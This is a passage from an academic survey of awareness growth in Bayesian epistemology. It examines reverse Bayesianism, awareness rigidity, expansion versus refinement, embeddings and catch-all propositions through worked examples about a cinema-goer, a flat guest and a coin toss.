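An agent can have several ways of stating her old tautology, so Steele and Stefánsson define the old domain T* as the one that covers the fewest possibilities after her awareness grows. Before the cinema-goer thought of dramas, she was certain of "French or German" and of "thriller or comedy". With dramas included, "French or German" covers all six possibilities and "thriller or comedy" only four, so T* is "thriller or comedy". If T* were "French or German", her credence in a thriller given T* would equal her unconditional credence in a thriller. Both that credence and her credence in a comedy would have to stay at 0.5, leaving nothing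 for dramas.

Awareness rigidity handles the physicist example but not the cinema owner example. When every old possibility splits, the rule keeps all the old credences, so the credence in thrillers would have to stay at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the rule for refinement. The example also counts against the desirability rule.

The surprise party could be an expansion or a refinement, depending on what the man had been considering. Steele and Stefánsson class it as an expansion, which is right if he had been considering a list of reasons for the visit, such as an affair or a chat. A party is then one more reason, and given that one of the old reasons is true, he can think an affair as likely as before. But he may have thought only about how close the two are. In that case, "warm friends" splits into friends who are planning a party and friends who are not. That is a refinement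 by Steele and Stefánsson's own test of length, and his change of mind violates awareness rigidity.

Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an agent can rationally violate the rule in cases of expansion. They suspect that she sometimes can, since new awareness may unsettle her old opinions, but they give no example. One could try to build one from their recipe. Suppose that our cinema-goer knows the owner studied literature and believes that people who love literary dramas dislike thrillers. When dramas occur to her, she infers that the owner probably loves them, so if tonight's film isn't a drama, it is more likely to be a comedy than she had thought. But her inference depends on another new proposition, that the owner loves dramas, which splits the old possibilities, so the case mixes expansion with refinement. It is hard to see how a new possibility could change the relative probabilities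 of the old ones without some such link, which may be why the rule looks safer for pure expansion.

In their book, Steele and Stefánsson also state when reverse Bayesianism holds for a pair of old propositions. Awareness rigidity must hold for both, and the new possibilities must either be incompatible with both or have their probability split between them in the old ratio. That is why thinking of dramas could change the probability ratio of German to French films without changing that of thrillers to comedies. When the conditions are met, the old ratio is preserved by arithmetic, so Steele and Stefánsson don't regard its preservation as a norm.

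### Did awareness grow, or did she correct a mistake?

A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that the propositions in the examples change when awareness grows. The physicist's old proposition would be "the speed is constant, as Newtonians understand that", and his new one would include the relativistic version. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this is ad hoc and makes the rule of little normative interest. If the cinema-goer bet on a thriller yesterday, the same films win her the bet today, whatever she has since noticed about their language. She cares about her credence in that proposition, and a rule that stops applying to it whenever the ratio of her credences changes cannot guide her.

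Others might say that she is correcting sloppy reasoning, since she knew that the owner was simple-minded and so should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked the connecting idea that a film's language can be easy or difficult. Whether they are right depends on details the story leaves open. If she already associated simple-minded owners with thrillers, she did reason badly, and noticing language difficulty only prompted her to correct the mistake. But if she connects them only through easy language, she could not have reached the conclusion with the propositions she had.

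Even so, she may now regard her earlier credences as flawed. Steele and Stefánsson accept this description and credit the philosopher Alan Hájek with asking why rationality should require her to preserve ratios she has found to be flawed.

### One step or two

Bradley separates the first response to a new possibility from any later inference, so he can accept that she ends up at 62:38 but attribute that to the later inference rather than to the growth in awareness. He prefers to start from cases with no new information, to separate the effects of a larger domain from those of evidence and reasoning.

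His proposal can reproduce her numbers. If a thriller has probability 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, her credences in the two genres stay equal only if her credence in easy language is 0.5. Suppose she first responds with that credence, then thinks of the owner and raises it to 0.8. By Jeffrey's generalisation of conditionalisation, her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8·0.7 + 0.2·0.3 = 0.62.

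Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be an odd, spontaneous learning event that is hard to rationalise. She learns nothing new between the steps, since she knew about the owner all along. Between the steps, she would have to assign easy language a probability of 0.5 while knowing something that, by her own standards, makes it 0.8.

The first of two further difficulties concerns desirability. In the interim, 70 per cent of her credence in thrillers is in easy ones, so if she values easy thrillers at 8 and difficult ones at 0, a thriller is worth 5.6, not 6. The gap between the genres shrinks from 4 to 3.6, which violates the desirability rule before she has thought of the owner. To keep the value of a thriller at 6, she would have to value difficult ones at about 1.3. The two-step account can therefore save the rule for credences and still fail to save the rule for desirabilities.

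The other difficulty is that an unrestricted second step can account for any change in belief. Jeffrey's generalisation, applied to the finest possibilities, can turn 50:50 into 62:38 or 99:1. Someone who violates reverse Bayesianism for no reason could therefore claim to have obeyed it for an instant and then made an inference. The two-step account needs an independent way of identifying what happens in the second step.

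Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, restricts the second step to learning something with certainty. On this rule, called extended Bayesianism, there must be an interim credence function Q on the larger algebra and some evidence E such that

- Q(A) = P(A) for every old proposition A;
- P+(B) = Q(B given E) for every proposition B in the larger algebra.

In Piermont's example, a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4 or C with 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests exclude the second. If he first divides his credence in C equally, each variant gets 1/8, and excluding the second leaves him with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The ratio of A to B is still 2:1, but the ratio of A to C has gone from 2:1 to 4:1. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the evidence excludes nothing. The setting covers only refinement,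 in which the old possibilities are divided more finely and no new ones are added.

The patient may do all this at once and never hold the interim credences, but the two-step theory can still have testable consequences. Piermont proves that, unless the old credences treated the evidence as impossible, the rule is equivalent to two conditions on the credences before and after. First, a proposition with credence 0 stays at 0. Second, an old proposition that the evidence leaves wholly intact never becomes less likely relative to any other old proposition. So if the patient used to prefer a bet on F to a bet on E and now prefers the bet on E, he must have ruled out some part of F.

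However, extended Bayesianism handles the cinema example badly. The cinema-goer rules nothing out, since she still has a credence of 0.2 in difficult language, so the rule requires her to stay at 50:50. One could add a proposition about the owner's taste in films and say that she learned it for certain. But this evidence is compatible with every old possibility and settles none of them, and in such cases only the first condition, about credences of 0, still applies. The rule would then allow 99:1 as well as 62:38. Piermont finds this appropriate, because evidence unrelated to anything the agent had in mind is like a paradigm shift and can change her beliefs radically.

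A case should count as two steps only if the second step has an input of its own. The patient's case meets this condition, because the doctor could have described the variants on Monday and excluded one on Tuesday. On Monday night the patient would then have had good reason to hold the interim credences and to buy insurance on that basis. The physicists also had time between hearing of relativity and accepting it, and they had evidence to weigh, so relativity is the weakest example against Bradley. The cinema owner is the strongest example, because the cinema-goer only has to think through what she already knows. She might take a minute to remember what the owner is like, but there is no reason why a rule of rationality should protect her ratios for that minute. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, revising awareness and extending beliefs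 to cover it, but both seem to belong to Bradley's first step.

### Arguments for conditionalisation applied to awareness growth

Another way to look for a rule is to ask which arguments for conditionalisation still work when awareness grows. Pettigrew examines six. Three appeal to practical gains and losses, such as losing money on bets, and each has a counterpart that appeals to accuracy and leads to the same result. An agent's credences are more accurate the closer they are to 1 in truths and 0 in falsehoods.

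| Argument for conditionalisation | Result for refinement | Result for expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to conditionalise have the highest expected utility or accuracy (Brown; Greaves and Wallace) | No constraint | No constraint |
| Other plans guarantee a loss of money or accuracy (Lewis; Briggs and Pettigrew) | Old credences must be a weighted average of the planned new ones | The same |
| After learning, the old credences recommend the conditionalised ones (Gallow, and a practical version) | Keep the old credences | No constraint |

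To calculate the expected utility of a plan for learning, an agent has to know what she would learn in each possible world. She can't do the same for awareness growth, because her possibilities don't specify what she will think of next. One could extend her credences on her behalf to cover this, and the argument would then favour keeping the old credences. Pettigrew objects that this assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whose credences should be used to evaluate the change.

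David Lewis's Dutch book argument does carry over. If an agent's old credences are not a weighted average of the new ones she might adopt under her plan, someone can offer her bets before and after the change that together guarantee her a loss. This requirement is very weak. In Pettigrew's example, someone gives credence 1/2 each to Jan's being on the left and on the right. If he comes to divide the left into socialists and communists, he will lower his credence in the left to 5/12, and if he comes to divide the right, he will lower his credence in the right to 5/12. These dispositions look arbitrary, but they balance out, so nobody can exploit them. The cinema-goer's move from 0.5 to 0.62 also satisfies the requirement if some other thought would have taken her to 0.38. Since one can always suppose such a balancing disposition, the requirement doesn't restrict any single change.

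Dmitri Gallow's argument gives the strongest result. An agent who learns something stops caring how accurate she is in the worlds it excludes, and conditionalising then maximises expected accuracy by her old credences. Refinement excludes no worlds, so she maximises expected accuracy by keeping her old credences in the old propositions. This is awareness rigidity for refinement, which Steele and Stefánsson reject. In an expansion, her old credences don't cover all the possibilities, so she can't use them to calculate expected accuracy. None of the six arguments therefore supports awareness rigidity for expansion, where it is most plausible.

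Pettigrew doesn't accept Gallow's result for refinement without qualification. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives credence 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. If he then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, he may reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises his credence in "liberal" to 1/2. The new distinction undermines the way he set his credences but, unlike in Steele and Stefánsson's examples, it isn't evidence about Jan. The example is convincing only if equal division was reasonable to begin with. Someone who divides equally among the positions he knows of will change his credences about Jan each time he hears of another.

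Pettigrew argues that Gallow's argument binds an agent only while her old credences retain authority for her. He assumes that the same evidence can permit different credences, so hers have authority only because she sees the world through them. Becoming aware of a new possibility may lead her to step back from them. This typically happens when she realises that she would now have different credences if she had known of the possibility from the start. Usually only some of her credences lose their authority. Someone who rethinks her credences about Jan's politics, for example, need not rethink those about the number of white rhinos.

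An expansion of awareness can also expose a flaw in the old credences. Someone who gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative will pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it is true. While he thinks these are the only possibilities, he expects to break even on the three bets together. When he realises that Jan might be a leftist, he sees that he could lose £3 and cannot gain anything. This gives him a reason to change his credences, but it doesn't determine how he should divide the remaining probability among the original three possibilities once he gives some to "leftist".

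Pettigrew holds that no norm determines when credences should keep their authority, so his view also permits credences to change for no reason. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in rain tomorrow and later, without learning or noticing anything, has credence 0.6. Measured by squared distance from the truth, the two credences have a total inaccuracy of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while holding 0.5 both times would have given 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by the later time she can no longer choose 0.5 for both times, and that keeping 0.4 would be better than switching only if it stays dry. By the same reasoning, the punter who hears of a third horse could move Speedy from 0.6 to 0.3 and Steady from 0.4 to 0.6 without violating any norm, provided her old credences had lost their authority for her.

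## Which new proposition an old attitude attaches to

Even if an agent's old credences should still constrain her new ones when her awareness grows, she has to settle which of her new propositions the old credences are about. Mahtani uses two short examples to show that there can be more than one candidate, and that applying reverse Bayesianism to all of them leads to a contradiction.

### The other tenant and the other tails

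A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower. Her credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. It then occurs to her that another tenant might live there.

Until now, "Bob" and "a tenant" were equally likely. If they have to stay equally likely, the other tenant gets a credence of 0. The same happens if the rule applies only to incompatible propositions. "Landlord" and "tenant" are incompatible and cover all the possibilities, so each must stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so Bob must stay as likely as the landlord, which leaves 0 for the other tenant. The guest can't start the other tenant at 0 and raise the credence later, because conditionalisation never raises a credence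 of 0.

Mahtani thinks the guest should keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let "a tenant" become more likely than "the landlord". If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each.

In the second story, a spectator watches someone toss a fair British ten pence coin. He believes the tails side always shows a lion, so he has credence 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in the coin landing lion side up. He then becomes aware that some ten pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If he reasoned like the guest, he would keep heads and the lion equally likely at 0.4 each, and his credence in tails would rise to 0.6. He would then be willing to bet on tails at worse than even odds just because some coins have a different picture on that side. He should instead keep heads and tails at 0.5 and divide the credence in tails between the lion and Stonehenge.

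| The flat | Before | After | The coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | none | 0.2 | Tails with Stonehenge | none | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old credences and the logical relations between the propositions are the same in both stories, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could give the right answer in both. She tests Steele and Stefánsson's condition that the ratio between the credences in two old propositions stays constant if the new possibility is incompatible with both. The other tenant is incompatible with the landlord and with Bob, so the condition correctly keeps their ratio. But Stonehenge is incompatible with heads and with the lion, so the condition keeps that ratio too, and wrongly raises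 tails to 0.6.

Awareness rigidity doesn't solve the problem either. It gives the right result for the guest, whose old domain, in Steele and Stefánsson's sense, is "landlord or Bob". But the spectator's old domain is "heads or lion", which again makes heads less likely than tails.

### The general contradiction

Bradley accepts Mahtani's objection and restates it in a general form. Suppose that an agent has thought of only two possibilities, L and R, which are incompatible, and that she then becomes aware of a third, M, which is incompatible with both. She can describe the change in two ways:

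- **As an expansion of {L, R}.** M is a new possibility next to the old ones, so the ratio of L to R stays the same: P+(L)/P+(R) = P(L)/P(R).
- **As a refinement of {L, not-L}.** Being R and not being L used to come to the same thing, and "not-L" now splits into R and M. So the old credences stay the same: P+(L) = P(L) and P+(not-L) = P(not-L).

If P+(L) = P(L) and the ratio is unchanged, then P+(R) = P(R). But P(L) and P(R) sum to 1, so P+(M) = 0.

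The argument works for any expansion of this kind. When the cinema-goer had thought only of thrillers and comedies, "comedy" and "not a thriller" covered the same possibilities. Her discovery of dramas is an expansion if her old credence was about comedies and a refinement if it was about films that aren't thrillers. So whether her discovery is an expansion or a refinement doesn't depend only on which possibility she thinks of. Steele and Stefánsson recommend treating a mixture of the two as two successive episodes, but Mahtani points out that the guest has only one new thought, which can't be split into two episodes.

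### Attitudes to propositions nobody has thought of

Mahtani thinks these credences leave out part of what the guest and the spectator thought at the start. She holds that people have attitudes to many propositions they aren't consciously considering, and that these attitudes consist in, or cause, dispositions to bet, agree or be surprised.

Suppose the guest runs the kitchen tap, which disturbs the shower, and the singer shouts a complaint to the landlord on behalf of Bob and himself as tenants. If this were her first visit, to what looked like communal accommodation, she would be mildly interested to learn of another tenant. If she were an old friend of Bob and the landlord, had often stayed in their small flat and had never heard of anyone else living there, she would be astonished. She had not considered in either case that there might be another tenant. Mahtani argues that on Bradley's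 account she had no attitude to this possibility, so the difference in her surprise has no psychological explanation. On Mahtani's own account she had a different attitude to it in each case, perhaps a higher credence on the first visit.

If she had a credence all along, conditionalisation may explain what happens to it. The tone of the singing could both bring another tenant to mind and be evidence for one, so her credence in "a tenant" would rise. The spectator might see a Stonehenge coin, which is no evidence about how this coin will land, so his credence in tails would stay at 0.5. Mahtani offers this only as a sketch. It doesn't cover people who think of a new possibility without getting any evidence, though she notes that Bayesians have the same problem with a philosopher who suddenly sees how three familiar propositions are related. She also leaves aside radically new concepts and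 how small children learn.

Bradley replies that a disposition to bet isn't always a credence. He imagines that he has never heard of quetzals but would accept even odds on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q". He would therefore accept even odds that quetzals can fly. But this doesn't mean he believes it to degree 0.5, and the disposition gives him no reason to adopt that credence when he learns that quetzals exist. A person's bets reveal their credences only when they can rationally assess what the bets are worth.

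The objection is strong for someone who has no idea what a quetzal is, but weaker for the guest, who knows what tenants are and has seen the flat. But her other beliefs may explain her surprise even if she had no credence in another tenant. The old friend believes that Bob and the landlord share their news with her and that nobody else lives there, and the shout contradicts both beliefs. Bradley could say that she works out a credence from such beliefs when the question first comes up. The existing beliefs of the guest and the spectator would then explain why they should respond differently, and neither would need hidden credences in the new possibilities.

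### Matching old propositions to new ones

Bradley prefers a solution from Roussos, who divides awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent settles what her new propositions are and which of them correspond to her old ones. In the second, belief extension, she applies a rule such as reverse Bayesianism to the propositions she has matched. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases look like counterexamples because the rule skips the first stage.

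An embedding is a map that assigns to each proposition in the old algebra the proposition that stands for it in the new one. Bradley gives two embeddings for an agent who starts with {L, R} and ends with {l, m, r}:

| Old proposition | Expansion map | Refinement map |
|---|---|---|
| L | l | l |
| R | r | m or r |
| L or R | l or r | l or m or r |
| L and R | contradiction | contradiction |

Both maps preserve "and" and "or", but only the refinement map preserves "not". In the old algebra, R is the negation of L. The refinement map sends R to "m or r", which is still the negation of l. The expansion map sends R to r, which isn't. It also sends the old tautology to "l or r", which can be false. A third map sends L to "l or m" and R to r, so that M splits L instead of R. These three are the only embeddings if L's counterpart must include l and R's must include r.

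With e(A) for the new proposition that stands for the old proposition A, and T for the old tautology, awareness rigidity becomes

P+(e(A) given e(T)) = P(A) for every old proposition A.

Here e(T) is the old domain, T*. Under the expansion map, l and r keep their ratio and m can take any credence below 1. Under the refinement map, l keeps its credence, and the credences in m and r sum to the old credence in R. The contradiction arises only if the agent uses both maps at once, treating both r and "m or r" as counterparts of R. The guest should use the expansion map, with Bob as r, and the spectator should use the refinement map, with the lion as r and Stonehenge as m.

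A drawback of this solution is that the rule no longer preserves the agent's credence in every sentence she used to understand. The guest understood "the singer is a tenant" and gave it 0.5. The expansion map transfers that 0.5 to "Bob", so "a tenant" has no old credence to preserve, and its new credence follows from those in Bob and the other tenant. Mahtani warns, much as Steele and Stefánsson do, that the rule would be empty if every change in awareness produced new propositions. If an agent could choose her embedding afterwards to fit whatever credences she had ended up with, the rule would be closer to empty, but it would still constrain her. Starting from 0.5 each for L and R and giving 0.2 to M, she could justify 0.4 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.5 for L and R, but none of the three maps would allow 0.2 and 0.6.

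### What makes an embedding right

Roussos's formal model leaves open how agents match their old propositions to new ones. He proposes that they do this conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery doesn't disturb. He works this out for a special case and calls the proposal partial. Bradley uses intuition to classify the flat example as an extension and the coin example as a refinement, and says reverse Bayesianism still needs a fuller account of the grounds for choosing one embedding over another.

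One plausible basis for choosing the new proposition is the agent's reason for her old credence. The spectator gave 0.5 to tails because the coin was fair, and 0.5 to the lion only because he thought every tails side had one. The discovery of Stonehenge coins refutes his belief about tails sides but doesn't affect his belief that the coin is fair, so his 0.5 attaches to tails. The guest presumably gave 0.5 to Bob because she knew of two people in the flat and couldn't tell whose voice it was. She gave 0.5 to "a tenant" only because Bob was the only tenant she knew of, so her 0.5 attaches to Bob.

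If this is right, people who had the same credences can need different embeddings after the same discovery. Suppose the landlord had told the guest that he does half of the singing in that shower. She would have given him 0.5 for that reason, and "a tenant" 0.5 because somebody else must do the rest. When she thinks of another tenant, she should leave the landlord at 0.5 and divide the other half between Bob and that tenant. The refinement map is now the right one, even though the flat, her old credences and the discovery are the same as before.

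This makes it harder to state the rule as a function of the agent's old credences, because P doesn't include her reasons, just as V didn't include the cinema-goer's reasons for valuing thrillers at 6. People often forget why they hold an opinion, and sometimes they never had a definite reason. An agent who remembers only that she gave L and R 0.5 each cannot tell which embedding preserves her old reasoning.

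### The value of a comedy under different embeddings

The choice of embedding also affects desirabilities, and by a larger amount. Suppose again that the cinema-goer thinks of dramas, gives them a probability of 0.2, values them at 9 and extends her old attitudes conservatively.

Under the expansion map, her old opinion about comedies is still about comedies. As worked out earlier, comedies are then still worth 2 and the visit is worth 5.

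Now suppose that "comedy" was just her word for a film that wasn't a thriller. Her credence of 0.5 and her value of 2 then belong to "not a thriller", which now covers comedies and dramas. Dramas take 0.2 of the 0.5 and leave comedies with 0.3. By the averaging rule, the value x of a comedy must satisfy

(0.3·x + 0.2·9)/0.5 = 2,

so x is about −2.7. She has learned nothing about comedies, and the value of one has fallen from 2 to well below 0.

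| What the old attitudes were about | Thriller | Comedy | Drama | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers and comedies | 0.4, worth 6 | 0.4, worth 2 | 0.2, worth 9 | 5 |
| Thrillers and films that aren't thrillers | 0.5, worth 6 | 0.3, worth −2.7 | 0.2, worth 9 | 4 |
| Comedies and films that aren't comedies | 0.3, worth 4 | 0.5, worth 2 | 0.2, worth 9 | 4 |

If an evening at home is worth 4.5, she should go to the cinema under the expansion map and stay home under either refinement. So her decision depends on what she meant by a word before she had any reason to distinguish its two meanings.

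A value of −2.7 need not be a mistake. Suppose she had spent many evenings watching films that weren't thrillers, some of them dramas she never recognised as such, and those evenings were worth 2 on average. Then if the dramas were good, the comedies must have been bad. But if she arrived at 2 by imagining a comedy, comedy should keep the value 2.

Her credences and values may also have come from different sources. Suppose the cinema advertises that half of its films are thrillers, and that she imagined a comedy when she judged the alternative. Her credence of 0.5 was then about films that aren't thrillers, and her value of 2 was about comedies. The sensible result seems to be credences of 0.5 for thrillers, 0.3 for comedies and 0.2 for dramas, with values of 6, 2 and 9. The visit is then worth 0.5·6 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·9 = 5.4. None of the three maps gives this result. The refinement map gets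 the credences right but requires the wrong value for comedies, and the expansion map gets the values right but requires thrillers and comedies to stay equally likely. She can't use the refinement map for credences and the expansion map for values, because the desirability rule entails awareness rigidity under the same map. She has to give up the desirability rule or accept a value that she has good reason to reject.

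### Treating all awareness growth as refinement

De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesians never face the choice between expansion and refinement. An orthodox Bayesian, in her sense, holds that credences should be probabilities and that agents should conditionalise. He also interprets credence 1 as absolute certainty and the tautology as what is necessary, whether logically, metaphysically or because one could establish it without experience. Her argument, applied to the cinema, has four steps:

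1. What is necessary doesn't change when someone thinks of a new possibility, so the tautology cannot change either.
2. It isn't necessary that a film is a thriller or a comedy, so "thriller or comedy" was never the tautology, even for someone who had thought of no other genre.
3. The algebra contains the negation of every proposition in it. It therefore contains "neither a thriller nor a comedy", which is a catch-all.
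4. When the cinema-goer thinks of dramas, the catch-all splits, and all her old propositions remain.

Bayesians usually think they would have to add a catch-all to an agent's algebra to leave room for later discoveries. De Canson argues that an agent with limited awareness already has one, even if she never thinks of anything new. De Canson describes awareness growth as an increase in the power to discern. Someone who learns that poems can be in prose or verse draws a distinction within poetry, and someone who first hears of short stories draws one within the books that are neither novels nor poems.

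Since every old proposition persists, the agent doesn't need to choose an embedding. The difficulty in Mahtani's stories remains, but it now concerns the agent's initial credences. If the guest's algebra contains "tenant" and "Bob", it also contains "a tenant other than Bob" from the start, so the first two were never the same proposition for her. What she should think later depends on how much more likely she found "a tenant" than "Bob". If she gave both 0.5, she was certain that there was no other tenant, and conditionalising could not change her mind. On this view, the mistake was in her old credences, which were overconfident.

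### Objections to the catch-all

De Canson traces the term "catch-all" to the philosopher of science Abner Shimony, who used it in 1970. Shimony kept catch-alls out of probability calculations by including only the hypotheses under consideration in each scientific investigation. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that nobody can reliably assign a probability to a catch-all, since it is equivalent to a disjunction that includes all the theories nobody has thought of. A physicist in 1890 could compare how well two classical theories fitted the evidence, but could not say how well an unknown third theory fitted it. Steele and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion because they doubt that an agent could understand a catch-all.

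De Canson replies that a person can know a lot about a proposition without being able to specify its content. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental writing has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a book of poems, even if she can't name another genre. A physicist who knows how many once-successful theories have failed may be confident that no one has formulated the right one yet.

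She also doubts that anyone can say what makes catch-alls especially unintelligible. If understanding "novel" required listing all novels, nobody would understand it. If it requires only recognising a novel when one sees it, the person with the wrapped book understands "neither a novel nor poems" equally well. A layperson told that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands those no better than "something else".

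These replies show that some agents can have reasonable credences in a catch-all, but not that everyone can. The book's recipient relies on what she knows about her friend, and someone without such information has little basis for choosing between 0.01 and 0.3. De Canson accepts that some catch-alls are hard to assess, but argues that many ordinary propositions are too, and that Bayesians usually assign credences to those anyway.

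Her other argument is against leaving the catch-all out. Without it, the cinema-goer has a credence of 1 in "thriller or comedy". As de Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation*, she should then be willing to bet her life that the film is one or the other. This would be absurd, since failing to think of another genre is different from believing that there is none. A defender of smaller algebras could answer that the offer of such a bet would make anyone wonder about other genres, so her awareness would change before she answered. But then her credence of 1 is a guide to how she would act only as long as nothing important depends on it. The defender's answer is also little help when, as in Iceland in 1904, a great deal depends on the decision and nobody raises the question.

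De Canson allows that an algebra may reflect what the agent herself takes to be possible. If she is positively convinced that all films are thrillers or comedies, then "thriller or comedy" is her tautology, and it would be rational from her own point of view to bet her life on it. If she later discovers dramas, her tautology changes. There is no catch-all to split, so her awareness grows by expansion, and the question of which embedding to use arises again. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson treats such agents as part of a more general problem for orthodox Bayesians, who require people to recognise every necessary truth. She also thinks these agents are unlike the cases that philosophers usually discuss.

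Computer scientists have a more structured version of the catch-all. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) builds on a framework by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo in which agents know that they may be unaware of some propositions but cannot express those propositions. The states an agent considers contain "shadow propositions", which stand for the agent's vague idea of what it is missing. One can then treat the growth of awareness as matching a new proposition to one of these placeholders. Choosing the match is the same kind of choice as choosing an embedding. Dramas go next to comedies if the cinema-goer's placeholder was for an unknown genre, and under comedies if it was for an unknown kind of comedy. The paper's example is a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He may change his methods of proof and his beliefs about what is true, though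 he hasn't learned that anything has happened.

### How good is something nobody has thought of?

De Canson's argument is about credences. But in Jeffrey's theory, an agent who gives a catch-all a credence above 0 also has a desirability for it, which creates a problem for the desirability rule.

Suppose the cinema-goer had a catch-all from the start. She gave 0.4 each to thrillers and comedies and 0.2 to any other genre. Knowing nothing about other genres, she valued the catch-all at 4, like an average evening. When she thinks of dramas, she moves 0.15 of the 0.2 to them and values them at 9. If the catch-all has to keep its value of 4, the value y of the genres she still hasn't thought of must satisfy

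(0.15·9 + 0.05·y)/0.2 = 4,

so y = −11. Because she has discovered a genre she would love, she has to expect any remaining unknown genre to be far worse than anything she has ever considered. It would be more reasonable to conclude that 4 was a poor guess.

Under refinement, the desirability rule requires V+(A) = V(A) for every old proposition A, including those that describe the agent's options. If all awareness growth is refinement, thinking of something new can never change the value of an option she already had. The visit to the cinema stays at 4 however good dramas are, whereas under the expansion map it rose to 5 straight away. So someone who accepts de Canson's view of awareness growth has a strong reason to reject the desirability rule, at least for the catch-all, whose old value the agent had little basis for.

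## Awareness growth that changes what an agent values

When the cinema-goer first becomes aware of dramas, a visit to the cinema can become worth more to her even though she likes thrillers and comedies as much as before. In other cases, a new concept changes what a person likes. A rule that fixes the values of old propositions does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Derived and fundamental changes

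For the most specific possibilities w in which a proposition A is true, Jeffrey's averaging rule becomes

V(A) = the sum of V(w)·P(w given A)

A change in V(A), the value of a proposition A, is derived if it comes from a change in the probabilities P(w given A), and fundamental if it comes from a change in the values V(w). Neither term covers a change that comes only from a shift in the zero point of Jeffrey's value scale.

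| Rule | Derived change, from new odds among the old possibilities | Fundamental change, to the old possibilities themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness rigidity | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Karni and Vierø's invariant risk preferences | Allows it | Forbids it |
| The desirability rule | Forbids it | Forbids it |

The table describes expansion, which leaves the old possibilities as specific as they were. The distinction is less clear for refinement. Suppose a shopper finds two brands of eggs equally good and values a box of either at 6. She then hears for the first time that some hens live in cages and others outdoors. She thinks brand X has a 0.9 chance of coming from caged hens and brand Y a 0.1 chance, and she values a box from caged hens at 1 and a box from outdoor hens at 7. Brand X is now worth 0.9·1 + 0.1·7 = 1.6 to her and brand Y 0.1·1 + 0.9·7 = 6.4. The gap between them has grown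 from 0 to 4.8, which violates the desirability rule.

It is hard to say whether this change is derived or fundamental. A box of brand X was one of the most specific outcomes she distinguished, so she had no earlier values for its caged and outdoor versions to compare with her new ones. Perhaps she already disliked animal suffering, and her algebra contained the proposition "a hen suffered for these eggs", to which she gave almost no credence. Hearing about cages then raises that credence, and the change is derived. It still violates awareness rigidity, as did the cinema-goer's inference about the owner. Or perhaps she began to care about animals only when she pictured the cages. The change is then fundamental, though she may value the two brands exactly as in the first case.

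### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on many of the most important decisions in a person's life. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) set out her argument and reply to it in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*.

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as when a blind person gains sight. Paul builds on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room and cannot learn there what it is like to see colour, whatever other people tell her. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be in a similar position, because her decision depends partly on what being a parent would be like, and she can find that out only by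 becoming one. On Paul's view, she therefore has no adequate basis for assigning the option a value, so she cannot choose rationally in the usual way. The difficulty is greater if the experience would also be personally transformative, meaning that it would change her basic preferences. Paul suggests that such a person could choose based on the "revelatory" value of finding out what the experience is like.

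Steele and Stefánsson accept that some people are in this position and that the change they face is radical, but deny that it makes rational choice impossible. They argue by elimination that the person is anticipating awareness growth. If she merely didn't know which of several possible experiences she would have, she would face the ordinary uncertainty that decision theory was designed for. Being unable to give those experiences precise probabilities wouldn't make her situation extraordinary enough either. They conclude that she doesn't know what the possible experiences are.

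Their example of parenthood includes both kinds of growth. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had not known about, in which she can still function reasonably well (an expansion). Or she may realise that how much she enjoys her child's company depends on how sociable the child is (a refinement).

The elimination is not quite complete. Mary can already consider the proposition that she sees red, so she may be aware of the possibility and lack only acquaintance with it. Steele and Stefánsson say that their model is consistent with Paul's idea that the agent can list the outcomes but doesn't know their values. An agent who expects her awareness to grow must already represent the outcomes in some crude way, so their reply doesn't depend much on whether Mary's case is really one of unawareness.

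### Valuing the catch-all

In Steele and Stefánsson's model, the prospective parent considers events E1 to En, which she can describe but perhaps not in full detail, and a subjective catch-all. The catch-all is a modest placeholder that they accept for an agent who expects to think of something new. We can infer how she values it from her preferences. Suppose she gives the describable events a total credence of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for the catch-all, and having a child is better than remaining childless by 2 given the describable events. If she is indifferent overall, remaining childless must be better by 8 given the catch-all, since 0.8·2 = 0.2·8.

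In their book, Steele and Stefánsson use the same reasoning to make sense of caution about solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. A policymaker may prefer it given each outcome she can describe and still maximise expected utility by rejecting it. But the method doesn't cover the case where she suspects that every event on her list splits in some way she can't describe, because she then has no fully specified cases with which to compare the rest.

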